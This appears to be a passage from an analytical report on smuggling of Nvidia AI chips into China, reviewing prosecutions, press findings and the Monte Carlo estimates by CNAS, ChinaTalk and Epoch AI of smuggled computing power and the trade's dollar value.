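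Epoch AI's list contains three more cases of over a thousand chips. It attributes about 10,000 H100s, worth $250 million, to the Singapore company Aperia; about 5,600, worth $140 million, to a man named Li Ming; and about 1,600 to ALX Solutions in California. Taiwan has also begun to prosecute smuggling cases. EconoTimes reports that in August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people over 130 servers with B300s, a faster version of the B200, and alleged that 74 of the servers, containing about 600 chips, entered China.

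### What reporters found in China

Prosecutors mostly see how chips leave legal trade. Reporters have learned more about how the chips are sold in China, partly because dealers there can sell openly and need customers to find them. Epoch AI collected the reporters' main findings.

In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than 70 distributors were offering banned chips on online marketplaces. Its reporters contacted 25 of them, many of whom said they had dozens of chips a month. In August the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. It spoke to 11 sellers, one of whom said companies bought 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. Another described an order of 2,000 chips for $103 million.

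The Information also found extensive smuggling in 2024. Its reporting seems to be the source for two other large deals on the Epoch AI list, arranged by brokers who called themselves William and Mike. William arranged the sale of 2,400 chips for $120 million to a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation. Mike brokered the sale of 4,800 chips for $230 million.

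At the other extreme, the list includes a student with six A100s and a Shenzhen merchant with 60. Most of the figures on the list come from what sellers told journalists. Dealers have reason to exaggerate to a potential customer, and a shop that advertises H100s may not have any. But reporters saw some contracts and photographs of the goods, so the larger deals are more believable than the shop counts.

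The largest press figure comes from the Financial Times, which reported in July 2025 that smugglers had brought at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in the roughly three months after Washington restricted the H20 in April. One seller, Gate of the Era, handled nearly $400 million of this. The B200 was the most sought-after chip and the easiest to find, although Nvidia had launched it only the year before. Assuming that B200s made up 55% of the chips, Epoch AI estimates that the $1 billion bought about 24,000 chips, with the computing power of 44,000 H100s.

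The Financial Times finding and the Supermicro indictment appear to be independent, and they support each other quite well. Journalists in China saw large numbers of B200s in the spring of 2025, and eight months later prosecutors in New York alleged that $510 million of servers, some with B200s, had gone to China in the same weeks.

### Nvidia's replies

Nvidia is not a defendant in the Supermicro case, and prosecutors do not accuse it of taking part. After the December indictment, an Nvidia spokesperson told reporters the company was "cooperating with the U.S. government and law enforcement", according to Farrell.

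Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to senators in early December that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from its "customer's customer's customer", according to Oreskovic. This fits the Supermicro case, in which Nvidia sold chips to Supermicro, Supermicro sold servers to Company-1, and Company-1 allegedly passed them to buyers in China. It fits the Megaspeed case less well, because Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed bought some of its hardware directly from Nvidia.

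Inquisitr reports that Huang said Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips, and that he promised to "get to the bottom" of it. This is weaker than a denial, and Nvidia's own count had fallen 50,000 chips short. Huang did not say that his staff had since found them.

Huang also has a personal stake in the answer, because he has acknowledged an affair with a former head of Megaspeed. He resigned over the affair in November 2026, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said the Justice Department has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

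### Why the cases do not add up to a total

Epoch AI added up the cases it knew of in April 2026 and got about 157,000 chips, with the combined computing power of 282,000 H100s. That equaled roughly a quarter of the AI computing power China had obtained lawfully or made itself. Epoch AI warns that the true total could be higher or lower, so the sum is not a minimum even if there are cases nobody has found.

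The true number could be lower than 282,000 H100-equivalents, because the allegations may be wrong or overstated. Supermicro and Megaspeed make up nearly nine-tenths of that total, and no court has yet confirmed the number of chips in either case. If only half of Company-1's purchases reached China and Megaspeed's missing chips are found in a Malaysian warehouse, the total drops to about 100,000. In one of the five US prosecutions that EconoTimes reviewed, a judge excluded key evidence. Goods can also be diverted from lawful trade without reaching China, as happened with much of Hao Global's stock and allegedly with 56 of the 130 servers in the Keelung case.

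Adding up cases can also count the same chip twice. A smuggled chip is diverted and, in most cases, is then sold in China, so it can appear in both an indictment and a newspaper report. The Financial Times often mentioned Supermicro machines in its report on the $1 billion trade, and Gate of the Era dealt in them. Some of those machines may well be the ones in the indictment, but the trade probably included others, since the paper also found products from Dell and Asus. Epoch AI could not tell how large the overlap was, and left the $1 billion out of its total of diverted chips.

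The December indictment raises the possibility that the two biggest entries also overlap. In April, Epoch AI counted both Megaspeed and Company-1 in full because it thought they were separate companies with separate suppliers. Prosecutors now say that Shao bought servers from the same manufacturer for Megaspeed and its customers. If some of those purchases went through Company-1, and Megaspeed then imported the servers, they could appear in both figures. The order for more than 1,000 servers is probably additional to the $2.5 billion, because a Japanese company was to place it and Company-1 is in South-East Asia, but it could still overlap with Megaspeed's missing chips. Only a list of serial numbers would show whether the figures overlap, and neither the prosecutors nor Nvidia has published one.

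Despite all this, the sum may not be too high, because it leaves out every chip that neither prosecutors nor reporters have noticed, and there may be a great many of these. Even a large scheme can stay hidden for a long time. Earthmade's alleged shipments ended in 2024, but the indictment came only in September 2026, too late for the April 2026 list. The small dealers whom reporters met in 2024 hardly appear in the prosecutions.

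Epoch AI concludes that undetected smuggling outweighs the errors, and calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100-equivalents. But the range it gives a 90% chance of containing the true total starts slightly lower, at 290,000, which leaves about a 5% chance that the total is smaller still.

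## Models that estimate the smuggled total

Estimating the total from known cases requires guessing how much smuggling has gone unnoticed. Three groups have published models for this. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated how many chips smugglers brought into China in 2024. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, added an estimate for 2025. Epoch AI then modelled both years afresh. For the two years together, ChinaTalk's central estimate is 452,000 H100-equivalents and Epoch AI's is 660,000. These are fairly close, but the models share evidence and assumptions, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent models would be.

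### How a Monte Carlo estimate works

All three groups use Monte Carlo simulation, a way of calculating with numbers known only as ranges. Suppose between 38 and 150 dealers sell smuggled chips in China, and the average dealer sells between 204 and 12,000 a year. Multiplying the low ends gives about 7,800 chips a year, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Neither result is likely, because both inputs would have to be at the same extreme at once.

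A Monte Carlo program picks a random value from each range and multiplies them. One draw might be 60 dealers selling 3,000 chips each, for a total of 180,000. The next might be 110 dealers selling 400 each, for a total of 44,000. The program repeats this thousands of times and sorts the results. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%.

The estimator also has to decide how likely each value in a range is. A common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which a value twice the median is as likely as one half the median. Its median is the square root of the low end times the high end, so the example can be worked by hand:

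- dealers: √(38 × 150) ≈ 75.5
- chips per dealer: √(204 × 12,000) ≈ 1,565
- chips per year: 75.5 × 1,565 ≈ 118,000

A lognormal distribution has a long upper tail, so a few very large values raise the mean well above the median. In this example, the median dealer sells 1,565 chips, but the mean is about 2,700.

More draws do not make the ranges more accurate. If real dealers each sell 50 chips a year, the program's estimate will be wrong however long it runs.

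### Dealers multiplied by sales

The ranges in the example come from Grunewald and Fist. They started from the Wall Street Journal's count of about 70 sellers, which their own search of Chinese websites roughly matched. They assumed that the true number could be half or double that, because some shops may have nothing to sell, some dealers may run several shops, and the largest dealers may not advertise. They also assumed that the average dealer sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month.

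The published median is about 140,000 chips for 2024. Epoch AI reran the model and reports a 90% interval of 17,000 to 772,000. If the sales range is a 95% interval, as Epoch AI reads it, multiplying the number of dealers by sales per dealer by hand gives 19,000 to 745,000. This one multiplication therefore accounts for most of the published result. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from sales per dealer, because the top of that range is 59 times the bottom, compared with only four times for the number of dealers.

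The sales range is also the weakest part of the model. Grunewald and Fist write that the press reports they collected suggest an average of about 200 chips per dealer per year. At that rate, seventy dealers would sell 14,000 chips a year, below the bottom of the published interval. The model uses that average as the low end of its range, which makes the median about eight times as high as the press average would. Grunewald and Fist chose the higher range because reporters had described single orders of up to 4,800 chips and the most professional smugglers may avoid reporters. But they also note that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders than small ones, which is a reason to use a lower range.

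Two rough checks support a figure near 100,000. A Chinese start-up founder told the Financial Times in 2024 that there were more than 100,000 H100s in the country. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers with controlled chips and 75 for single cards. Sellers who gave their stock had an average of about 1,200 chips in servers or 400 as cards. Applying those averages to every listing gives:

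57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

This is the stock advertised on one date, while the model estimates how many chips are smuggled in a year. Some listings were probably fake, and several dealers may have advertised the same goods. Grunewald and Fist call the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

Their model has a second pathway, in which a cloud company in South or South-East Asia orders chips in bulk, keeps some for real customers and sends the rest to China. They assumed one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. The middle values of these ranges give roughly 60,000 chips. They assigned a 75% chance that only the dealer pathway operated on a large scale in 2024, 20% that both did, and 5% that the whole framework is wrong.

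The 20% now looks too low. In each of the two largest known cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, one company ordered tens of thousands of chips, though many of those shipments came in 2025. The chips missing from Megaspeed were 37% of its imports, close to the low end of the assumed range. To estimate the number of possible fronts, Grunewald and Fist counted local cloud companies in Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, but not in Malaysia, where many of Megaspeed's chips went.

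Other assumptions may make the estimate too high. Grunewald and Fist looked for ways large-scale smuggling could succeed, and they say this probably led them to underestimate how hard it is.

### Adding 2025

ChinaTalk published its estimate, by analyst Aqib Zakaria, in the spring of 2026, shortly before Epoch AI's own report came out. Epoch AI dates the estimate to April 2025, but that must be a mistake, because the article discusses the Supermicro indictment of March 2026.

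For 2024, Zakaria used the CNAS median of 140,000 chips and counted each chip as one H100, because he assumed smugglers would mostly choose H100s and H200s. For 2025, he ran a new simulation with 200,000 draws. He expected more smuggling that year because Nvidia was shipping the B200, which he rates at about 2.5 H100s, and because the H20 ban left Chinese buyers short of chips for running finished models. The result was 312,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 176,000 to 565,000.

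Before the Supermicro news, the same simulation gave a median of 240,000. Zakaria then raised the lower bound on smuggling, which increased the median by 30%, or 72,000. He describes this as a sign of how unstable the estimate is. If one indictment can change the median that much, the 90% interval is probably too narrow. Its upper end is only about three times its lower end, while the upper end of Epoch AI's interval for the same year is nearly seven times the lower end, even though the two estimates use much of the same evidence.

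The interval for both years together has a different problem. ChinaTalk gives it as 193,500 to 1,345,000, and these figures are simply the sums of the ends of the two yearly intervals:

- 17,500 + 176,000 = 193,500
- 780,000 + 565,000 = 1,345,000

That is correct only if the errors in the two years are perfectly correlated, so that a very low figure for 2024 always comes with a very low figure for 2025. Otherwise, an overestimate in one year would sometimes offset an underestimate in the other, and the true 90% interval would be narrower.

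### From alleged cases to a total

Epoch AI made two estimates. The first starts from diversion, the point where chips leave lawful trade. It takes the number of chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, reduces it to allow for false or exaggerated reports, and divides the result by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has been discovered.

The alleged total is 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts the two largest cases individually. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips did. It then multiplies the whole list by a general accuracy factor with a median of 80%. Taking the middle of each range gives a rough version of the sum:

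| Evidence | Alleged H100-equivalents | Share assumed to have reached China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000 | 75% | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 50% | 55,500 |
| All other cases | 30,000 | 100% | 30,000 |
| Total | 282,000 | | about 191,000 |
| After the 80% accuracy factor | | | about 153,000 |

Dividing 153,000 by different detection rates gives very different totals:

| Detection rate | Smuggled through 2025, in H100-equivalents |
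|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

The total rises by about 920,000 if the true detection rate is 10% rather than 25%, but falls by only about 420,000 if the rate is 80%. Uncertainty about detection therefore raises the top of the range much more than it lowers the bottom. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of about 530,000 for this half of the model, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

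The text of Epoch AI's report gives a 90% range of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, but a note to the report gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The model probably used the note's range, because a lognormal distribution with that range has a median of √(0.10 × 0.60), or 24.5%. The difference matters only at the low end of the estimated total.

No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on the detection rates for tax evasion, which it puts at 25%, and corporate fraud, which it puts at 33%. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a chip smuggler can find earlier shipments in company records, while a customs officer who seizes a parcel of drugs usually learns only about that parcel.

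This is a sensible reason for choosing a rate well above that for drugs, but a single rate for all smuggling is crude, because large schemes are probably easier to detect than small ones. A 25% detection rate implies about 460,000 undetected H100-equivalents, more than three times everything Company-1 bought in the Supermicro case. If schemes as large as that one are usually detected, the estimate is too high. But thousands of small dealers could move many chips without appearing in an indictment.

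Detection also takes time. Earthmade's alleged shipments in 2023 and 2024 came to light too late for Epoch AI's list. Adding that case to the model at the same detection rate would raise the estimate by about 27,000 H100-equivalents, if Earthmade shipped 8,500 H100s. But discovering an old case means that investigators have now detected a larger share of past smuggling, so the detection rate for 2024 should rise too. If the rate stays at 25%, each old case added to the list will raise the estimated total, even if no more chips have been smuggled.

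Dividing by a low detection rate also magnifies errors in individual cases. Megaspeed's missing chips contribute 55,500 H100-equivalents to the table above before the accuracy factor, but about 178,000 to the final total at a 25% detection rate. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since said it visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the company's chips. Nvidia did not say how many it found there. If Nvidia is right, the diversion estimate should fall by more than a quarter, though the December indictment is evidence against lowering it.

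### Sales inside China

Epoch AI's second estimate is based on resale and closely follows the CNAS model. For 2024 it uses the same 38 to 150 dealers and the same 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer. For 2025 it widens the range to 20 to 200 dealers, because reporters published fewer counts that year. It also raises the upper limit on sales per dealer to 40,000 chips a year for the months of the H20 ban, to account for dealers as large as Gate of the Era.

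Epoch AI changed how the program draws the sales. In the CNAS model, one draw sets the average for every dealer. If that draw is 10,000 chips, all 75 dealers in effect sell 10,000 each, so the totals vary enormously. With a separate draw for each dealer, the total would vary too little, because high and low sales would mostly cancel out and the total would nearly always be close to 75 times the mean. Epoch AI chose a compromise in which good and bad years affect all dealers, but each dealer's sales also vary separately.

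The change narrows the interval and raises the median. With one shared draw, the median total is 75.5 times the median dealer's sales, or 118,000 chips. With entirely separate draws, it would be about 75.5 times the mean, or roughly 200,000. Epoch AI's version falls in between. Part of the gap between its estimate and the CNAS estimate therefore comes from the model's structure rather than from new evidence about dealers.

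Some companies arrange their own smuggling instead of buying from dealers. To account for them, Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers, with a 90% range of 57% to 96%, and scales up its total to match. The 82% figure raises the total by 22%. Epoch AI bases this assumption on the fact that every known diversion case involved middlemen. However, reporters find middlemen because middlemen look for customers, so schemes without them may be harder to find.

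The resale half gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Averaging the two estimates

Since a smuggled chip is normally both diverted and resold, the diversion and resale estimates should give the same total. Epoch AI combined them by taking a random result from each and averaging the two, with more weight on diversion, where indictments give specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

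An average that leans towards 530,000 rather than 700,000 ought to come out below 615,000. It is higher because of the long upper tails. In a simplified example, each half gives 200,000, 500,000 or 1.4 million with equal probability, so each has a median of 500,000. Averaging every possible pair gives nine results:

200,000; 350,000; 350,000; 500,000; **800,000**; 800,000; 950,000; 950,000; 1,400,000

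The median is now 800,000 because one high draw is enough to raise a pair's total, while a low total needs two low draws. Extreme totals also become rarer, which narrows the interval. Epoch AI says its method has both effects.

Averaging random draws is an odd way to combine two estimates of the same quantity. In a typical draw, the program might average 300,000 and 1.5 million, although they can't both be true. Treating the estimates as independent measurements and giving more weight to the more precise one would give about 600,000, with an interval of roughly 270,000 to 1.3 million. The difference in the median is small compared with the other uncertainties.

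The narrowing is harder to justify. The low end is 180,000 in the diversion half and 230,000 in the resale half, but 290,000 in the blend. That would be reasonable if the errors in the two halves were independent. They may not be entirely, because both halves rely on press reports, and five sellers appear in the evidence for both. Those five account for only about 9,000 chips in the diversion list, but if reporters generally exaggerate or miss things, that would affect both halves.

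### The estimates by year

The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. Epoch AI compiled most of the figures, and in doing so converted the CNAS estimate into H100-equivalents and produced a combined chip count for the CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates. The 2024 H100-equivalent figure in the ChinaTalk column is the one Zakaria took from CNAS.

| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
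|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Chips, both years | – | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
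| H100-equivalents, both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The yearly medians don't add up exactly to the medians for both years combined, for the same reason that averaging raised the median discussed above.

The estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips. For 2025, Epoch AI's chip count is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its total in H100-equivalents is 54% higher. Epoch AI assumes about half of the chips smuggled that year were B200s or B300s, which gives an average of 1.7 H100-equivalents per chip, compared with 1.4 in the ChinaTalk estimate. The converted CNAS figure for 2024 averages about 0.76 per chip because a third of the chips are assumed to be A100s.

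Chips and H100-equivalents are easy to confuse. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. This could be Epoch AI's count of 466,000 chips or ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents, or perhaps 380,000 chips.

Epoch AI also divides its 2024 total by quarter, in proportion to Nvidia's H100 production one quarter earlier. The quarterly estimates rise through the year because H100 production did, so they provide little evidence of how smuggling changed during 2024.

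### Smuggled chips as a share of China's computing power

Each group compares its estimate with a different total. Grunewald and Fist compare smuggled chips with all the computing power that China acquired in 2024, including H20s and Huawei's Ascend chips. They estimate that smuggled chips provided about 10% of the capacity for training models (range 1% to 40%) and about 6% of the capacity for running them (range 1% to 30%). The smuggled share is lower for running models because the legally sold H20s are well suited to that task.

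ChinaTalk estimated all the computing power available to Chinese companies at the time, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents:

- lawful imports: 460,000
- smuggled chips: 452,000
- Chinese-made chips: 904,000
- chips rented abroad: 1,026,000

Smuggled chips are 16% of this total and 25% of the chips inside China. The figure for rented chips is the least certain. Zakaria estimated it from known data centres used by ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and others, and multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered sites.

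Epoch AI estimates that about a third of China's AI computing power, excluding rented chips, was smuggled. Its figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents lawfully or from its own factories by the end of 2025. Its interval for smuggled chips therefore corresponds to a share of about 19% to 57%. With ChinaTalk's totals for lawful and Chinese-made chips, Epoch AI's central estimate would still give 33%, so the choice of total matters less than the estimate of smuggling.

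660,000 H100-equivalents is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, or roughly what Elon Musk's xAI had at the time. China owned just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its ownership data on 30 April 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026), so its figures for China from before and after that date are not comparable.

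The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Nick Corvino, checks the total another way, by estimating how much computing China needs. Corvino estimated that serving users takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. Since chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, this requires 431,000 of them. Training needs another 128,000, bringing the total to about 558,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, which gives 2.8 million, almost exactly Zakaria's total.

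The match is probably a coincidence. Corvino's total ranges from 1.9 million if 30% of the chips are in use to 5.6 million if 10% are. The method also seems to count idle chips twice, because it already allows for them before dividing by 20%. Dividing only the running chips, about 270,000 including those used for training, would give around 1.4 million. The method cannot distinguish smuggled chips from lawful ones, so even a reliable total would not show what share was smuggled.

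### How much evidence the models share

For 2024, ChinaTalk used the CNAS estimate directly, and the resale half of Epoch AI's model uses the same ranges as CNAS for the number of dealers and their sales. All three estimates therefore depend on the count of about 70 sellers and on the judgement that a typical dealer sells far more than the average of 200 chips a year in press reports. If that judgement is wrong, all three are too high for 2024, though the diversion half of Epoch AI's model would limit its error. For 2025, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI rely heavily on the Financial Times report of $1 billion in smuggled chips and on the Supermicro indictment.

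The three medians, all in the low hundreds of thousands per year, are not three separate confirmations. Only the diversion half of Epoch AI's model is largely independent of the CNAS method, and its central value depends on a detection rate borrowed from other crimes.

The range is more useful than the medians because the public evidence does not strongly favour any one figure within it. The known cases make it hard to argue for a total much below 100,000 H100-equivalents, even if half of Company-1's servers stayed outside China and Nvidia has found all of Megaspeed's chips. A total above 1.6 million would require both a very low detection rate and mostly accurate allegations.

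### Evidence since April 2026

None of the three models covers 2026. Epoch AI expected that prosecutions might reduce smuggling, but did not estimate by how much. Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS paper, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences by November, which would have kept up demand for smuggled chips. Grunewald now thinks that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The share is 52% by ChinaTalk's figures.

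Grunewald quotes a new figure from The Information, which reported that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped arrange shipments that brought about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. Its sources are two people who know her. Some of the chips may be the same ones that Megaspeed bought.

This report allows a rough test of the detection rate. If all 240,000 chips arrived by the end of 2025, each had the power of one H100, and none were on Epoch AI's list, the combined total would be at least 393,000 H100-equivalents. Only the 153,000 from the earlier calculation had been detected by April, so the detection rate would be at most 39%, which rules out rates of 60% or 80%. If most of the chips were already on the list under Megaspeed's name, the report would support that allegation but would not help estimate the detection rate.

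*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, states that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips do. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000. If the 1.5 gigawatts is the power drawn by whole data centres, it would run about 1.1 million H100s, or 750,000 B200s with the computing power of about 1.9 million H100s. If it is the power drawn by the chips alone, the chip counts double.

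Both readings are well above Epoch AI's median, and the higher one is also above its 90% interval. But the SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI figures may not measure the same thing. The SemiAnalysis figure dates from late 2026, so it could include a year of smuggling that the models leave out. "Restricted" chips could also include A800s and H800s that Chinese companies bought legally before October 2023. ChinaTalk counts nearly 240,000 of these.

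Customs records provide a third kind of evidence. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference would buy 130,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents at $15,000 to $25,000 each. This one route would then account for a fifth to a third of Epoch AI's central estimate.

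Such gaps can have innocent causes. For instance, Malaysia may record a server as an export to Hong Kong or Singapore while China records it as coming from Malaysia. Also, not every server contains AI chips. Still, the comparison doesn't depend on a count of dealers or a detection rate, so it checks the three models more independently than they check each other.

Searches for individual chips in public records find far less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 56 restricted chips in the purchases of Chinese universities and research institutes over six months. It also found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total, which is less than 0.5% of the gap in the Malaysian records. C4ADS says its numbers almost certainly understate the flow because it counted only chips named in the documents.

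### Data that would narrow the range

The most useful new data would be a list of which chips went where, which Huang's testimony in December did not provide. McGuire (2026) argues in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that investigators should work with Nvidia and all of its customers to find out how many chips went to each data centre in South-East Asia and elsewhere. Inspectors could then count the chips still there. Even a random sample of sites would let them measure the rate of loss, which would be much better evidence than a rate borrowed from tax evasion.

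Investigators could also use serial numbers to estimate the detection rate. The Financial Times described a trade that Epoch AI puts at about 24,000 chips, some of which may also be in the Supermicro indictment. If investigators could identify those chips and found that half were already in criminal cases, that would suggest prosecutors knew about roughly half of the whole trade, while finding only a tenth would make a detection rate near 10% more plausible. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some, release them and see how many turn up in the next catch. The method works only if press reports and criminal cases pick up chips independently. A dealer who attracts both reporters and prosecutors would make the detection rate look higher than it is.

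Chips that report their location would provide continuous data. Grunewald and Fist recommended this feature in 2025, and Tavenner describes growing interest in it among US policymakers. It would not help much with chips already in China, whose owners have no reason to switch it on, but the number of exported chips that failed to report would be an upper bound on the number newly smuggled.

Counting the dealers again would be easier than any of these. The 2025 estimate of 20 to 200 dealers is wide because hardly anyone repeated the 2024 searches, which a researcher could do from a desk. Data on how much each dealer sells would help even more, since the range for sales per dealer accounts for most of the uncertainty in the CNAS model, but collecting it would take interviews, invoices or court records.

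## The smuggled trade in dollars a year

The three models count chips and computing power, not money. Multiplying Epoch AI's yearly chip counts by the prices in known deals gives a trade of roughly $4 billion to $8 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $12 billion in 2025. This report made that calculation from published figures, and it is not Epoch AI's own estimate. The lower figure for each year uses manufacturers' prices, and the higher one is closer to what Chinese buyers paid.

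### Prices per chip

Epoch AI gives both a dollar value and a number of chips for seven of the cases on its list. Dividing the dollar value by the number of chips gives a price per chip.

| Case | Chips | Manufacturer's price per chip | Resale price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aperia | 10,000 | $25,000 | – |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | $25,000 | – |
| Leslie Zhou (the $103 million order) | 2,000 | $25,000 | $51,500 |
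| William | 2,400 | – | $50,000 |
| Mike | 4,800 | $37,500 | $47,900 |
| Supermicro | 80,000 | $31,250 | – |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | $34,000 | – |

The first five cases mostly involve chips of the H100's generation, which Nvidia calls Hopper. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases have higher averages than the $25,000 cases because many of their chips were B200s. Resale prices in China were around $50,000 and seem to include the rest of the server. Epoch AI says resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's.

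The 2025 resale price has to come from another source. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion in smuggled chips reported by the Financial Times into about 24,000 chips, or about $41,700 each.

### The yearly totals

| Year and price used | Chips (90% interval) | Total | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, manufacturer's price of $25,000 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | $4.2 billion | $1.7–11 billion |
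| 2024, resale price of $50,000 | the same | $8.45 billion | $3.3–22 billion |
| 2025, manufacturer's price of $31,250 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | $8.75 billion | $3.4–23 billion |
| 2025, resale price of $41,700 | the same | $11.7 billion | $4.6–31 billion |

The intervals reflect only the uncertainty about the number of chips, so the true uncertainty is wider. At manufacturers' prices, the trade doubled in a year because smugglers moved about two-thirds more chips and the average chip cost a quarter more.

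The lowest total for 2024 is probably a little too high. Epoch AI assumes that about 17% of the chips smuggled that year were A100s. If each A100 cost $10,000, the total falls to $3.8 billion.

The resale total for 2025 is probably too low. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Wu and Olcott, 2025), a Financial Times investigation, found racks of eight B200s selling for 3 million to 3.5 million yuan, or about $52,000 to $61,000 per chip. If B200s made up 55% of the 24,000 chips, as Epoch AI assumes, the rest would have sold for about $23,000 each, less than the manufacturer's price of an H100. The $1 billion was therefore probably spent on fewer than 24,000 chips, at a higher average price. Adding the 50% markup that Wu and Olcott found to the manufacturer's price of $31,250 would put the 2025 total at about $13 billion.

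### Circular prices

Some of these prices are assumptions. Prosecutors valued Supermicro's servers in dollars, and Epoch AI had to assume a price per chip to estimate the number of chips, so dividing the dollars by the chips only gives back the assumed price. For Megaspeed, reporters had a number of missing chips and seem to have multiplied it by the average price of everything the company imported to get $1.7 billion. Three cases at exactly $25,000 also seem more likely to reflect a standard conversion rate than three separate prices.

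Applying Epoch AI's diversion method directly to the dollar values avoids most of this problem:

- Supermicro: 75% of $2.5 billion is about $1.9 billion.
- Megaspeed: 50% of $1.7 billion is about $0.85 billion.
- The other cases on the list add about $0.77 billion, using $25,000 per H100 where no manufacturer's value is available.
- The sum is $3.5 billion, and the 80% accuracy factor reduces it to $2.8 billion.
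- Dividing by a detection rate of 25% gives about $11 billion through 2025.

The chip counts give $13 billion for the two years at manufacturers' prices. A gap in this direction is expected, since the diversion half of Epoch AI's model also gives a lower chip count than the combined estimate. The circular prices therefore have little effect on the total. The detection rate has a much larger effect. The same calculation gives $28 billion at a 10% detection rate and less than $5 billion at 60%.

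A smaller problem is that server prices also cover ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. Earthmade's order of 27 servers works out at about $35,000 per AI chip, if each server held eight. If those were H100s, about $10,000 of that was for the other parts and the server maker's margin. Totals based on server prices therefore overstate the value of the chips alone, but they are a fair measure of what buyers spent, because a data-centre chip is useless without a server.

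### Checks against other figures

Wu and Olcott used contracts and people who knew of the deals to estimate sales of more than $1 billion in about three months. At that rate, the trade would be worth at least $4 billion a year. The calculation above gives about $3 billion a quarter for 2025, about three times their estimate.

The Financial Times figure is a minimum, because the reporters could count only the deals they learned about. The Supermicro case suggests they missed much of the trade. With a 50% markup, the alleged $510 million batch from that spring would have sold for about $765 million, making this one scheme equal to three-quarters of all the sales the newspaper found.

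But those three months fell during the H20 restriction, and several distributors told Wu and Olcott that sales of smuggled chips dropped noticeably afterwards. Multiplying the three-month figure by four could therefore overstate sales in a normal year. If the reporters found nearly all the sales, the 2025 total would be about $4 billion or less, near the bottom of the 90% interval.

Many other outlets have repeated the $1 billion figure, which can make it look better supported than it is. For example, DIGITIMES's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels* cites Reuters, CNBC, The Register and Tom's Hardware, but all four were repeating the Financial Times.

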